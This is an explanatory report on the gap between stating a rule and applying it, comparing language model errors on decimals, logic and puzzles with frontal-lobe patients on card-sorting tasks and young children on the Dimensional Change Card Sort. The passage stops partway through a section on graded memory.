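# When Language Models State One Rule and Apply Another

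## Stating a rule, applying a rule, and telling which rule is applied

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state a rule correctly and then give answers that break it. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked how to compare decimals, the same model gave the textbook method of lining up the decimal points and comparing digit by digit from the left. It used the same two numbers as its worked example and correctly concluded that 9.90 is larger. OpenAI's GPT-4o made the same mistake and described the method equally well.

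Both models are now old, but researchers have found the same pattern in logic, poetry and simulated gambling. Similarly, some patients with frontal-lobe damage could say how they should sort a set of cards but kept sorting them another way. The reverse also occurs when a model reliably labels examples by a rule it cannot put into words. Zhang concludes that language models have separate pathways for explaining a procedure and for carrying it out. Whether the evidence supports this depends first on which rule a model was applying, which is harder to establish than it seems.

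### Three senses of "rule"

The *required rule* is the rule the task counts as correct. The *stated rule* is what a person or model gives in words when asked. The *applied rule* is the rule that best predicts their answers across a wide range of test items, including items chosen to separate rival rules. In Zhang's example, the required rule is the ordinary ordering of decimals, and the stated rule matches it. The applied rule is different, perhaps "treat the digits after the point as whole numbers", so that .11 is treated as larger than .9.

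An applied rule in this sense describes a model's behavior from the outside. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) use the same standard. Without looking inside the model, they accept its explanation of its answers if the explanation accurately describes what the model does on enough new examples, both like and unlike the ones it has already seen.

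A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Instructions, examples and the model's own earlier sentences can therefore all influence what comes next. But the model generates both its statement of a rule and its application of that rule through this process, which doesn't guarantee that the two agree.

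How much a correct statement of a rule shows depends on how the model got the rule. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, printed the full definition of a logical operator in every problem, so a model could restate it by copying. Other experimenters print labelled examples and leave the model to infer the rule. A model can also learn a rule in training, which adjusts its internal numbers to fit large amounts of text. This is how a chatbot can define a haiku when nobody has given it a definition in the conversation.

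It also matters whether the model states the rule before applying it, afterwards, or in a separate prompt. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had a model work out the best choice and then choose, all in one response, so the right answer was already written when the model acted. A statement that comes after the answer can be a rationalisation. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked for definitions and uses separately, which keeps either text from influencing the other. But a disagreement may then mean only that two differently worded prompts drew out different material. A contradiction within a single response is harder to explain this way.

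### Right and wrong statements, right and wrong applications

A solver's stated rule can be right or wrong, and so can its answer, which gives four combinations. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected data on all four in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used 480 puzzles, each with a few demonstrations of one coloured grid turning into another. The solver had to state the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The table converts their percentages back into counts for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that could run Python code. It saw every puzzle twice, once with the colours written as numbers and once as images.

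| | Right grid | Wrong grid |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated the intended rule** | 264 (numbers), 98 (images) | 11 (numbers), 94 (images) |
| **Stated some other rule** | 99 (numbers), 42 (images) | 103 (numbers), 218 (images) |

The raters could not classify the remaining 3 and 28 rules. "Some other rule" is a broad category. Of the 99 right grids in the lower left, about 76 came with a rule that fitted all the demonstrations but missed the designers' intended idea. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle, but Claude Sonnet 4 proposed taking the second smallest of the least frequent values. This happened to give the right grid, so anyone who scored only the grids would have credited the model with the intended idea.

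The mismatch in the decimal example belongs in the upper right cell. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes another mismatch, in a model moving through a simulated grid. In three collisions with a wall, the model correctly reported that its chosen direction was blocked and chose it anyway. In the lower right cell, the model has the wrong rule. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), which studies models that manage simulated businesses, likewise distinguishes failing to infer the situation from failing to act on a correct inference, and argues that the two failures need different remedies.

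The *knowing-doing gap* is the probability of a wrong application given a right statement:

gap = (right statement, wrong application) ÷ (all right statements)

For o3 this comes to 11 out of 275 (4%) with numbers and 94 out of 192 (49%) with images. Most of those 94 image cases do not show o3 stating one rule and applying another. Beger and colleagues also checked whether each grid matched the rule that came with it. With images, 97% of o3's scorable grids did, which leaves at most a dozen or so that departed from the stated rule. About half of the image answers contained visual errors, such as wrong grid dimensions or misplaced objects. A model that misreads the picture can apply the right rule to the wrong input, and the formula counts that as a failure to apply the rule.

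Writers use the term somewhat differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to mean that a model can write out the correct algorithm but cannot execute it. Schmied and colleagues measured something closer to identifying the best option but not taking it. They gave models a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. The standard algorithm scores each option by its average payoff so far plus a bonus for having been tried rarely, then picks the option with the highest score. Google's Gemma2 27B identified the right option in 87% of its calculations. In those cases, it took the right option only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it took the highest-scoring option among those it had already tried.

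Counting wrong choices as a share of correct statements, rather than of all steps, can change the conclusion. *PaperGuide* (2026) compares a specially trained 7-billion-parameter model with an ordinary one on a similar task. The trained model reasoned correctly in 16.5% of steps and both reasoned and acted correctly in 8.3%, compared with 13.7% and 5.7% for the ordinary model. Correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice therefore made up about the same share of all steps in both models (8.2% and 8.0%). As a share of the steps with correct reasoning, however, it was 50% for the trained model and 58% for the ordinary one. By the definition used here, the training narrowed the gap, though both models still reasoned wrongly in most steps.

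Chance also affects the scores, because random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues compute the error rate among concepts that a model had defined correctly, and on yes-or-no questions they double it, so that a score of 1 is equivalent to guessing. Their average of 0.55 for classification therefore means that the models answered about 27% of questions wrong, not 55%.

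Some researchers say a model "knows" something when they can read that information from its internal activity, rather than from what it states or chooses. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 7B had a 98.2% chance of ranking a random hazardous medical case above a random harmless one. In its written answers, the model detected 45.1% of the hazardous cases. The paper subtracts the second figure from the first to get a gap of 53 points, but this is not a knowing-doing gap in the sense defined above, because the first figure measures ranking and the second is a detection rate.

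### Why behaviour underdetermines the applied rule

The required rule is in the answer key and the stated rule is in the transcript. The applied rule is in neither, so it has to be inferred from the model's answers, and any finite set of answers fits more than one rule. A model that answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 may be comparing the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, or it may be treating the longer number as the larger. Asking which of 9.05 and 9.9 is larger distinguishes these rules, because the whole-number rule gives 9.9, which is correct, and the length rule gives 9.05.

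The philosopher Saul Kripke, interpreting Wittgenstein, turned this into a general sceptical argument, which *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies to language models. Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57. Their past sums all fit addition, but they fit equally well a function called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Nothing in the record determines whether the answer to 68 plus 57 should be 125 or 5. A language model's training data are also a finite record, and Barman and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a benchmark does not show which rule the model learned. They illustrate this with models that added almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on but collapsed on longer numbers, although the rule of addition is the same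 at every length.

An experiment can exclude particular quus-like rivals to a rule, though never all of them, by using *discriminating items*, on which two candidate rules give different answers. For example, ArticulateRules, the dataset that Sherburn and colleagues built, includes the rules "contains the word lizard" and "starts with the word lizard". Suppose the first is the required rule and the second is its rival, and that of 100 short strings, 40 start with "lizard", 40 lack the word, and 20 have it only in a later position. The two rules agree on the first two groups and disagree on the third, so those 20 strings are the discriminating items.

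| System | Right on the 80 shared items | Right on the 20 discriminating items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies "starts with", no slips | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Applies "contains", slips on one item in five | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| Guesses | 40 | 10 | 50% |

The first two systems have the same overall accuracy but are doing quite different things. The first system's 80% depends on how many of the test strings are discriminating. If only 5 of the 100 had been, the same system would have scored 95%. If the rules agree on a share *a* of the items, and a system applies the wrong rule with random slips at a rate *e*, it scores *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* overall and *e* on the discriminating items. With *a* at 0.8 and *e* at 0.05, that is 77% and 5%. A score far below one half on yes-or-no discriminating items indicates that the system is applying the wrong rule, because guessing would very rarely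 produce such a score. A guesser gets all 20 wrong about once in a million attempts.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, built a test around this idea. In the game, a scorekeeper reports which of two buttons pays, and partway through the reports may reverse, either because the payouts have swapped or because the scorekeeper has started to lie. A tempting shortcut is to call the scorekeeper a liar whenever the reports reverse. The test used four situations in equal numbers (payouts swapped or not, scorekeeper honest or lying), and the shortcut is right in two of them. When the prompt also included an independent check of one round, which settles whether the scorekeeper is lying, three large models agreed with the shortcut on only 52% to 56% of the items and scored 76% to 87%, so they were not applying the shortcut. Without the check, one of them, Qwen2.5-72B,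 answered "lying" every time the reports had reversed and 19% of the time when they had not, which is close to the shortcut. The rule a model applies is specific to the conditions tested, so a finding about one prompt may not hold for another.

A model with a perfect score may still be applying a different rule from the one being tested. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model with 100% accuracy on "contains the word lizard" might be using "contains the word lizard or zyrpluk", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that appears in no test string. They therefore alter the strings in many ways, such as putting a target word in capitals to see whether case matters, and aim for about 90% accuracy on kinds of alteration the model has not seen before. That seems to be about as much as a test of behaviour can show, and it is enough to reject the alternative rules that anyone has a reason to suspect.

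### Following a rule and conforming to it

Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, observes that every action conforms to infinitely many rules, because a rule can cite any condition that happens to be true at the time. A driver who stops at a red light on a Tuesday conforms to both "stop at red lights" and "stop on Tuesdays". Following a rule requires more than conforming to it, but philosophers disagree about what else is needed. On one view, the rule must guide the behaviour as one of its causes, rather than merely describe it accurately. Stricter versions also require the follower to intend to conform, or to be able to state the rule.

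In a different tradition, following a rule requires a shared practice in which others can correct and justify one's performance. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues on this basis that a machine can produce sequences that match arithmetic without following the rule of addition. Kripke also appealed to shared practice in answering his sceptic. Barman and colleagues reply that such a practice determines which continuation is correct but not what ability produces it. Researchers who run experiments on mismatches are trying to identify that ability.

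In this report, a model applies a rule if its answers conform to that rule over a range of cases wide enough to exclude the obvious alternative rules. The model need not be able to state the rule, since requiring that would rule out by definition the case we want to investigate, in which a model applies a rule it cannot put into words. Showing that the rule guides the model takes a different kind of experiment, in which researchers change something inside the model and see whether its answers change as the rule predicts.

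### Consistent wrong rules and scattered slips

A wrong application may come from a wrong rule or from a slip in carrying out the right one. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, when the middle line should have seven. All of that person's haiku will be wrong in the same way, whereas someone who knows the form but sometimes miscounts will write some correct haiku and others that are wrong in various ways. Errors from a wrong rule occur where it gives a different result from the required rule, and their direction can be predicted from the wrong rule. Slips can also occur where the two rules agree.

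The logic problems of Rao and colleagues show how far such an analysis can go. One of their operators, DREM, returns True only when its two inputs are the same. In the two-step problems, a model had to evaluate (A DREM B) DREM C. The result depends only on how many of the three inputs are True. The table compares it with the results of two familiar operators.

| Inputs that are True | Combinations | DREM | AND | OR |
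|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | False | False | False |
| One | 3 | True | False | True |
| Two | 3 | False | False | True |
| Three | 1 | True | True | True |

A model that used AND in place of DREM would go wrong only when exactly one input is True, which covers three of the eight combinations. Claude Sonnet 4 made 14 errors on 50 of these problems, and all 14 were the answers AND would give. If its errors had been equally likely on all eight combinations, the chance of all 14 falling on those three combinations would have been about one in a million. All six errors made by Meta's Llama 3.1 70B matched OR.

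Claude's errors could also reflect a plain bias towards answering False. In the seven-step problems, all 34 of its errors were False where the right answer was True, and Rao and colleagues suggest a default to False there. In the two-step problems, the case with three True inputs helps separate the two explanations, because AND gives the right answer and a bias towards False would sometimes give the wrong one. Claude made no errors on that case. If the bias had produced errors evenly across the cases where the right answer was True, there would be no errors on that case about 2% of the time. AND is therefore still the better description, but by a far smaller margin than one in a million. Claude also did not use AND throughout, since about 19 of 50 random problems should have exactly one True input and it seems to have got several of them right.

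Errors that look haphazard when runs are pooled can follow a consistent rule within each run. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), models had to write English under made-up grammatical rules, one of which involved the ending "-qw". In one run, Llama attached the ending to verbs, nouns and adverbs; in another, Qwen put it on every verb. The paper finds that a model tends to keep to one strategy within a run and may adopt a different one in the next. Beger and colleagues saw similar variation when they ran each model three times on 48 puzzles. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the stated rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases.

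Conversely, scoring can make a single slip look like a wrong rule. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) concerns tasks in which a model copies a text and replaces certain words according to rules. An earlier version of the scoring compared each line of the answer with the same-numbered line of the correct version, so a model that skipped one line could have every later replacement marked wrong even if it had applied the rules correctly. The revised scoring counts loss of place separately from faulty replacements, and also tracks changes to words that no rule covered.

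## Frontal patients who say the sorting rule and do not follow it

Frontal patients have damage to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead. The best-known descriptions of these patients breaking a rule they can state come from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Researchers have since given simpler sorting games to young children and versions of the test to language models.

### How the test works

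The person taking the test sees four key cards, which show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The person takes cards one at a time from a deck of 128 and places each with a key card. A card with three green circles, for example, matches the green stars by colour, the blue circles by form and the yellow crosses by number. The examiner explains none of this and says only "right" or "wrong" after each placement.

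The first rule is colour. After each run of ten correct placements, the examiner changes the rule without saying so, first to form, then to number, and then through all three again. Psychologists call each run of ten a category. The test ends when the person has completed six categories or run out of cards.

Some cards distinguish between the rules better than others. The deck consists of two identical sets of 64 cards, with one card for each combination of four colours, four forms and four numbers. In each set, 24 cards go under a different key card for each of the three rules, while 16 go under the same key card whether sorted by colour or by form. Someone who keeps sorting by colour after the rule has changed to form will therefore still hear "right" about a quarter of the time.

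For comparison with the scores, a person who sorted every card by colour would complete one category and then get about three quarters of the remaining 118 cards wrong, making about 88 errors. A person who placed every card at random would make about 96 errors and almost certainly complete no category.

### Milner's surgical patients

Around 1950, many psychologists doubted that the frontal lobes mattered much for thinking. Donald Hebb had tested patients of the Montreal surgeon Wilder Penfield before and after frontal operations and found little change in their intelligence scores. Brenda Milner, a psychologist who later worked with Penfield's patients, at first got similar results. Milner (1998) recalls in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography* that she then drew on experiments with monkeys. After large frontal removals, the animals could learn which of two objects earned a reward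 but had great difficulty when the experimenters reversed the rewards. The card test poses a similar problem for people, so Milner gave it to her patients before and after surgery.

She published the results in 1963 and 1964. Kolb (2022), in *Brenda Milner*, reprints these averages from the 1964 chapter:

| Region that surgeons removed | Categories before | Categories after | Errors before | Errors after |
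|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsolateral frontal (the upper outer surface) | 3.3 | 1.4 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Orbitofrontal (the underside) and temporal | 5.3 | 4.9 | 24.7 | 27.6 |
| Posterior | 4.5 | 4.6 | 39.8 | 31.0 |

The dorsolateral group was already behind before surgery, perhaps because the tissue was already diseased. After it, these patients completed fewer than half as many categories as before, while the other groups barely changed or made fewer errors. Total errors don't show how the patients were sorting, since the imaginary colour-sorter and the imaginary random sorter have similar totals. But Milner reports that these patients typically failed to adapt when the rule changed, which is perseveration.

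Milner's most striking case was K.M., who had injured both frontal lobes at 16. In 1938 Penfield removed roughly the front third of each. When Milner tested K.M. in 1962, his intelligence score was in the average range and his behaviour was socially appropriate. But he perseverated on the card test to an unusual degree, which a general loss of intelligence would not explain.

### What the patients said

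A patient can perseverate without knowing the required rule, so these scores do not show that anyone knew the rule and broke it. The evidence for that comes from what patients said while sorting, and there is much less of it.

Hans-Lukas Teuber, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied soldiers with head wounds. In *Unity and Diversity of Frontal Lobe Functions*, Teuber (1972) recalls patients who took one look at the cards and announced that the test could be done by "color, form and number". One patient correctly guessed that the examiner was starting with colour, predicted that the card in his hand would be wrong, and put it down anyway. He said, "You see - I am right - this one is wrong!" and kept placing cards wrongly and calling them wrong. Teuber thought the patient was aware of the contradiction but could not avoid it.

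If the description is accurate, this patient stated the required rule and judged his own responses correctly while still applying some other rule. Putting down one card in the expectation of hearing "wrong" could be a sensible way to check a guess, but doing so repeatedly is not. Teuber presents the patient as a type, however, and does not say how many patients behaved like this, for how many cards, or where their injuries were. The account is an anecdote from an experienced observer and cannot be used to calculate a rate.

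Teuber credits Milner with investigating this behaviour systematically in card sorting and a maze test. In the maze, patients had to find a hidden path across a board of 100 nail heads. A click signalled each error, and the patient then had to go back to the previous nail head. Kolb reports that frontal patients broke the rules of the maze far more often than other patients did. The figures he reprints cover categories, errors and broken rules, but not how many patients could say what they ought to be doing. Milner does not mention such remarks when she recalls the card-sorting work.

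Teuber also mentions two interpretations of the symptom. The first, which he attributes to Luria, Pribram and Homskaya, is that the patients fail to evaluate their errors. The second, which he attributes to Konow and Pribram's *Error recognition and utilization produced by injury to the frontal cortex* (1970), is that the patients often recognise their errors but cannot act on that recognition.

The first view rests on a detailed case study that did not involve card sorting. *An Experimental Analysis of the Behavioral Disturbance* (Luria, Pribram and Homskaya, 1964) describes a 43-year-old office worker with a massive tumour in the left frontal region. When she was asked to tap twice whenever the examiner tapped once, she repeated the instruction correctly, tapped once, and said she had done it right. When she was asked to show a fist if the examiner raised a finger, she said "I will raise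 my fist" while raising a finger. She learned to answer "left" to "one" and "right" to "two", and did so eight times without error. But when she also had to raise the matching hand, she sometimes said "right" and raised her left hand, or did not move at all.

She often echoed what was said to her, so she might have repeated some instructions without understanding them, but there is some evidence against this. When the examiner asked what he had told her to do, she answered "When you tap once, I tap twice", swapping the pronouns rather than just repeating his words. She could also pick a named symbol out of a row of up to twelve. The left-and-right task is weaker evidence, because the tumour had partly paralysed her right side. The damage extended well beyond the frontal lobes, and she died about a day after surgery. Luria and colleagues checked their results on other frontal patients but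 give no figures for them, and they themselves urge caution about this case.

Unlike Teuber's patient, this woman usually called her wrong responses correct, apparently because she compared her movement with the examiner's instead of with the instruction. She did somewhat better at spotting another person's errors, but her condition worsened before the team could repeat that test, and they called the result inconclusive. So there are at least two symptoms: stating the instruction while misjudging one's own response, and recognizing that a response is wrong but repeating it. Both interpretations could be right about different patients.

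### Telling patients the rules

A more controlled approach is to give patients the missing knowledge and see whether it helps. In *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test performance in patients*, Stuss, Levine and colleagues (2000) tested 35 people with frontal damage, 11 with damage elsewhere and 16 healthy volunteers. Everyone first sorted 128 cards in the usual way. The examiner then told them that the three possible rules were colour, form and number, and they sorted another 64. For the last 64 cards, the examiner told the patients that the first rule was colour and announced each later change of rule without naming the new one. The healthy volunteers skipped this round because they had little room left to improve.

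After hearing the list of rules, most of the frontal patients still completed fewer categories than the others. These were the patients with damage to the dorsolateral region on either side, or to the upper part of the inner surface, where the hemispheres face each other. Announcing the changes seems to have helped them much more, as the number of categories they completed more than doubled. Some of that gain may reflect practice, because all the patients went through the rounds in the same order.

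Stuss and colleagues add that many of the patients had named the three rules without prompting, though they do not say how many. They conclude that most frontal patients have the knowledge but have trouble using it. That goes somewhat beyond the experiment, because a patient who knows that the rule must be colour, form or number still has to work out from the feedback which one applies now.

To measure the gap between knowing the rule and following it, an examiner would have to ask the patient before each card which rule was now correct, then count how often a right answer preceded a wrong placement. Teuber's patient volunteered something like this information, but neither Teuber nor Stuss and colleagues collected it card by card. Asking might change the behaviour, since saying "form" aloud could remind the patient to sort by form.

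The effect of announcing the changes fits an earlier disagreement between Teuber and Milner. Teuber had at first found only slight impairment on the test after frontal injury, much less than after injury to the left parietal and temporal lobes. His team had been warning patients that the rule would shift, whereas Milner had not. When the team retested the patients without the warning, the difference between the two laboratories' results disappeared. Frontal patients therefore seem to have particular difficulty noticing or accepting that a rule has expired. If they had only lost the ability to follow a known rule, the warning should have helped them little.

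### Several ways to fail

Perseveration is only one way of doing badly on the test. Teuber also lists patients who have trouble discovering the rules at all and patients who abandon a correct rule for another that is not yet correct. Researchers call this last error set loss. Stuss and colleagues counted it whenever a patient made an error after at least three correct placements in a row.

Set loss and perseveration can occur separately. Ten of the patients in the Stuss study had damage to only the lower part of the inner frontal surface, though some of them also had dorsolateral damage. They did about as well as healthy volunteers on the standard test. But after the examiner listed the rules, their set losses rose from an average of 1.7 in 128 cards to 2.6 in only 64. Perseveration did not increase, and the set losses almost vanished when the examiner began to announce the rule changes.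 Stuss and colleagues suggest that the extra information made these patients reflect on something they had been doing automatically. That explanation is speculative, but the result suggests that more explicit knowledge of a task can sometimes make performance worse.

The label "perseverative" covers different things. In the stricter sense, perseveration means keeping a rule that used to work. But nine of the frontal patients never completed the first category, and the team scored them by how often they repeated whichever wrong rule they had started with. These patients had trouble leaving a rule that had never been correct.

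Feedback can also change what a patient does without changing the rule they follow. In *Multiple Levels of Control Processes for Wisconsin Card Sorts*, Kopp, Steinke and colleagues (2019) analysed 112 hospital patients with various neurological conditions, who took a shorter version of the test. After hearing "wrong", patients were less likely to persist with the old rule when it meant choosing the same key card again than when it led to a different one. Some of them may have responded to the feedback by avoiding that key card instead of abandoning the rule, and so continued to perseverate.

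Gläscher, Adolphs and Tranel (2019), in *Model-based lesion mapping of cognitive control using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, put numbers on a related idea with records from 328 patients. Their mathematical model gives each person a set of attention weights, one for each sorting rule. After the examiner says "wrong", the weights change as follows:

new weight = (1 − *p*) × old weight + *p* × feedback signal

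The feedback signal is zero for any rule that the placement followed and is split among the rules it did not follow. The number *p* is the person's sensitivity to "wrong". Suppose someone has a weight of 0.90 on colour and 0.05 on each of the other two rules, and a placement that matches only by colour is wrong. If *p* is 0.8, the weight on colour drops to 0.18. If *p* is 0.1, it drops only to 0.81, and colour keeps the largest weight until the person has heard "wrong" ten times in a row.

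The model has three other adjustable numbers, for sensitivity to "right", for how closely choices follow the weights, and for how narrowly attention is focused. Patients with a low *p* tended to make more perseverative errors. A low *p* describes well how they persisted, but it does not settle why. The model uses only placements and feedback, not what the patients said, so a patient who never registered the word "wrong" could have the same *p* as one who said "wrong again" and carried on.

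### How specific the failure is to frontal damage

Researchers agree that frontal damage often lowers scores on the sorting test, but they disagree about which damage matters. Milner found the deficit more consistent and longer-lasting after removal of tissue from the left frontal lobe. Stuss and colleagues found it after dorsolateral damage on either side, and their most impaired group had damage to the upper inner surface of the frontal lobes, a region that few earlier studies had singled out.

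Gläscher and colleagues instead linked both perseverative errors and low sensitivity to the feedback "wrong" to the right prefrontal cortex, and especially to the white matter beneath it, the fibres that connect brain regions. Their patient registry had more right-sided than left-sided damage, which alone could have produced this result, so they repeated the analysis on 239 patients chosen to balance the two sides and found the same right-sided link. Some of the damage linked to poor performance was further back, in the parietal lobe. Their results may differ from Milner's partly because she compared groups of surgical patients, while they compared patients across many small regions of the brain.

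A low score on the sorting test does not reliably show where the damage is. The patients with non-frontal damage in the Stuss study sorted as well as healthy people, but the study excluded anyone with severe language problems or a tendency to ignore one side of space. Either problem can lower a score for reasons unrelated to shifting rules. Gläscher and colleagues describe a consensus that the test is sensitive but not very specific to frontal damage, and note that a few studies found no special effect of frontal damage. Reitan and Wolfson (1994), in *A Selective and Critical Review of Neuropsychological Deficits and the Frontal Lobes*, had gone further and called the evidence for tests of specifically frontal function weak.

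For the comparison with language models, the exact location in the brain matters less than the variety of failures. A person or a model can score low on this test by never finding the rule, by failing to give up an old one, or by losing the rule halfway through. The person knows the required rule at the time in only some of these cases.

### Goal neglect

Card sorting requires people to discover the rule as well as follow it. In *Intelligence and the Frontal Lobe*, John Duncan and colleagues (1996) removed the need for discovery by telling people what to do. Pairs of letters and digits appeared side by side on a screen in quick succession. Participants had to read out the letters on one side and ignore the digits. Late in each trial, a plus or a minus sign appeared. A plus meant they should read from the right for the rest of the trial, and a minus meant the left.

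Some participants ignored the signs, although they could explain what the signs meant. Duncan and colleagues called this *goal neglect*, which means disregarding a task requirement that one has understood. Only a sign to change sides can reveal it, because a person who ignores a sign to stay on the same side will still respond correctly.

This is better evidence of a mismatch than most of the card-sorting reports, since the participants had the required rule from the start and could state it. But they explained the signs when asked, at a time when no letters were flashing past. This shows that they remembered the instruction, but not whether it came to mind when they needed it. Teuber's patient is harder to explain this way, because he was commenting on each card as he placed it.

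Goal neglect, in which someone understands and remembers an instruction but fails to carry it out, was common among patients with frontal damage. Healthy people showed it too, mainly those with low scores on a test of general intelligence, so it does not require brain damage. It can happen when a task is new and makes several demands at once.

### Patients who knew which decks were bad

Another frequently cited mismatch comes from a gambling game similar to the bandit problem that Schmied and colleagues gave to Gemma. In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy*, Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1997) asked people to draw cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but carried penalties so large that they lost money over time. The other two paid $50 a card but had smaller penalties and made money over time. The players were ten healthy people and six patients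 with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. The experimenters interrupted the game at intervals to ask the players what they knew about it.

Three of the six patients eventually explained which decks were good and which were bad but still chose badly, while three of the ten healthy players chose well without ever being able to explain the difference. These results look like a double dissociation between knowing which decks are good and choosing from them.

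Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) challenged the second half in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*. They suspected the original questions were too open-ended to bring out everything the players knew. When they asked healthy players detailed questions about each deck, those who chose well could nearly always report enough to justify their choices. The players' reports favoured the good decks more reliably than their choices did, so healthy people, too, can know which deck is better and draw from another one.

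Maia and McClelland did not test patients, so their results do not contradict the first half of the pattern, but the evidence for it comes from only three people. They also suggested a simpler explanation for the patients' poor choices. The bad decks look best at the beginning, before the large penalties arrive, and the patients may have had trouble giving up a preference they had learned from the early cards. The failure would then resemble perseveration on the card test, though this explanation would still need to account for why three of the patients could describe the decks correctly.

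In the gambling game, a player may also choose a deck that he knows loses on average because he hopes the next card will be lucky. This is a failure to apply a rule only if he was trying to maximise his long-run winnings. On the card test, a patient who puts down a card that he expects to be wrong has nothing comparable to hope for.

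## Children's card sorting and the problem of unequal tests

In the Dimensional Change Card Sort, a simpler game than the Wisconsin test, developmental psychologists have asked young children about the rule just before they sort a card. Many three-year-olds answer correctly and then sort the card by the old rule. But answering the question turned out to be easier than sorting the card, so these results may not show the clear mismatch between stated and applied rules that was missing from the patient studies.

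### Asking before the card

In a typical version, the child has two boxes, one marked with a red truck and the other with a blue star. Each card shows either a blue truck or a red star, so it matches one box by colour and the other by shape. In the colour game a blue truck goes with the blue star, and in the shape game it goes with the red truck.

Suppose the child sorts by colour first. After several correct cards, the experimenter says that the colour game is over and that they are now playing the shape game, in which trucks go in one place and stars in another. When the experimenter asks where the trucks go, the child points to the red truck. The experimenter then hands over a blue truck, saying "Here's a truck", and the child puts it with the blue star.

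In this game, unlike in the Wisconsin test, the experimenter names each rule and announces the change, so the child has nothing to discover. Every card is also a discriminating item, which is not true of the Wisconsin deck.

Zelazo, Frye and Rapus described the mismatch in 1996 in *An Age-Related Dissociation Between Knowing Rules and Using Them*. They sometimes asked children about both new rules before every card. Three-year-olds always pointed to the correct boxes but still sorted the cards by the old rule.

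Kirkham, Cruess and Diamond (2003), in *Helping children apply their knowledge to their behavior on a dimension-switching task*, repeated the standard game with three- and four-year-olds. A child passed by sorting at least five of the six cards correctly after the switch. Eight of the 19 three-year-olds (42%) and 11 of the 12 four-year-olds (92%) passed. The questions about the rules barely tested the children, since only seven of the 119 who played this game or one of three variations on it ever answered one wrongly.

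The age at which children can switch rules varies from study to study. In *Development of reference assignment in children*, 5 of 20 three-year-olds and only 16 of 24 five-year-olds switched. But in both studies, most children sorted either every card correctly after the switch or every card incorrectly. A child who was guessing would get all six wrong about once in 64 attempts, so the children who failed were applying the old rule rather than guessing.

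The difficulty also affects how children judge someone else's sorting. Kirkham and a different group of colleagues showed in 1999 that when three-year-olds watch a puppet sort the cards, they "correct" it for switching to the new rule and approve when it keeps to the old one. Luria's patient similarly called her own wrong responses right.

### What the question leaves out

Munakata and Yerys (2001), in *All Together Now*, objected to the inference from these results to a split between knowledge and action. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

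1. If a child passes one test and fails another, the trouble lies in something that only the failed test requires.
2. The question and the card differ in more than knowing and acting. "Where do the trucks go?" mentions one feature, and only one box shows a truck. The card shows a truck that is also blue, and blue things have been going in the other box.
3. The child may therefore fail on the card because of this conflict, and not because sorting is an action.
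4. If so, a question that contains the same conflict should produce the same error.

So they asked questions that named both features, such as "Where do the blue trucks go in the shape game?" Children who had sorted by the old rule now tended to answer by it too.

The reverse change has the matching effect. Three-year-olds have little trouble sorting a yellow truck by shape, because neither box is yellow and the colour points nowhere. Putting the two changes together gives four cases:

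| | One relevant feature | Two features in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer a question** | "Where do the trucks go?" Mostly right | "Where do the blue trucks go?" Often wrong |
| **Sort a card** | A yellow truck. Mostly right | A blue truck. Often wrong |

Whether a three-year-old succeeds depends on the column and hardly at all on the row. The original finding came from comparing the top left cell with the bottom right one, which differ in both row and column.

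Another weakness of the simple question is that a child who had never heard of the shape game could answer it by looking for the box with a truck on it, so a correct answer need not draw on the rule. Kirkham and colleagues raise this possibility and ask why, if children can do that, they can't also do it when the experimenter hands them a card and calls it a truck. The likely reason is that they can see the card is blue, and its color distracts them from its shape.

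The children also usually answer by pointing to one of two boxes. "Saying" in this experiment is therefore much like sorting, and it doesn't require them to put a rule into words.

Six-year-olds show a similar pattern in a harder game. They first use a speaker's words to judge whether the speaker is happy or sad, and then have to switch to using the tone of voice. They can say which tones are happy and which are sad, but they keep judging by the words. *When simple things are meaningful* (Blackwell, Cepeda and Munakata, 2009) reports that they also answer questions about the tones wrongly when the questions contain the conflict between words and tone.

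### One memory that is strong enough for one test

Munakata's explanation is that a child can remember a rule more or less strongly, which psychologists call a *graded representation*. A weak memory of the new rule is enough to answer a question when nothing conflicts with it, but not enough to overcome the habit the child formed while sorting the earlier cards.

As an invented example, suppose the strength of the new rule in a child's memory ranges from 0 to 1. Answering the simple question requires a strength of at least 0.2, while sorting a conflicting card correctly requires more than 0.5, the strength of the old habit.

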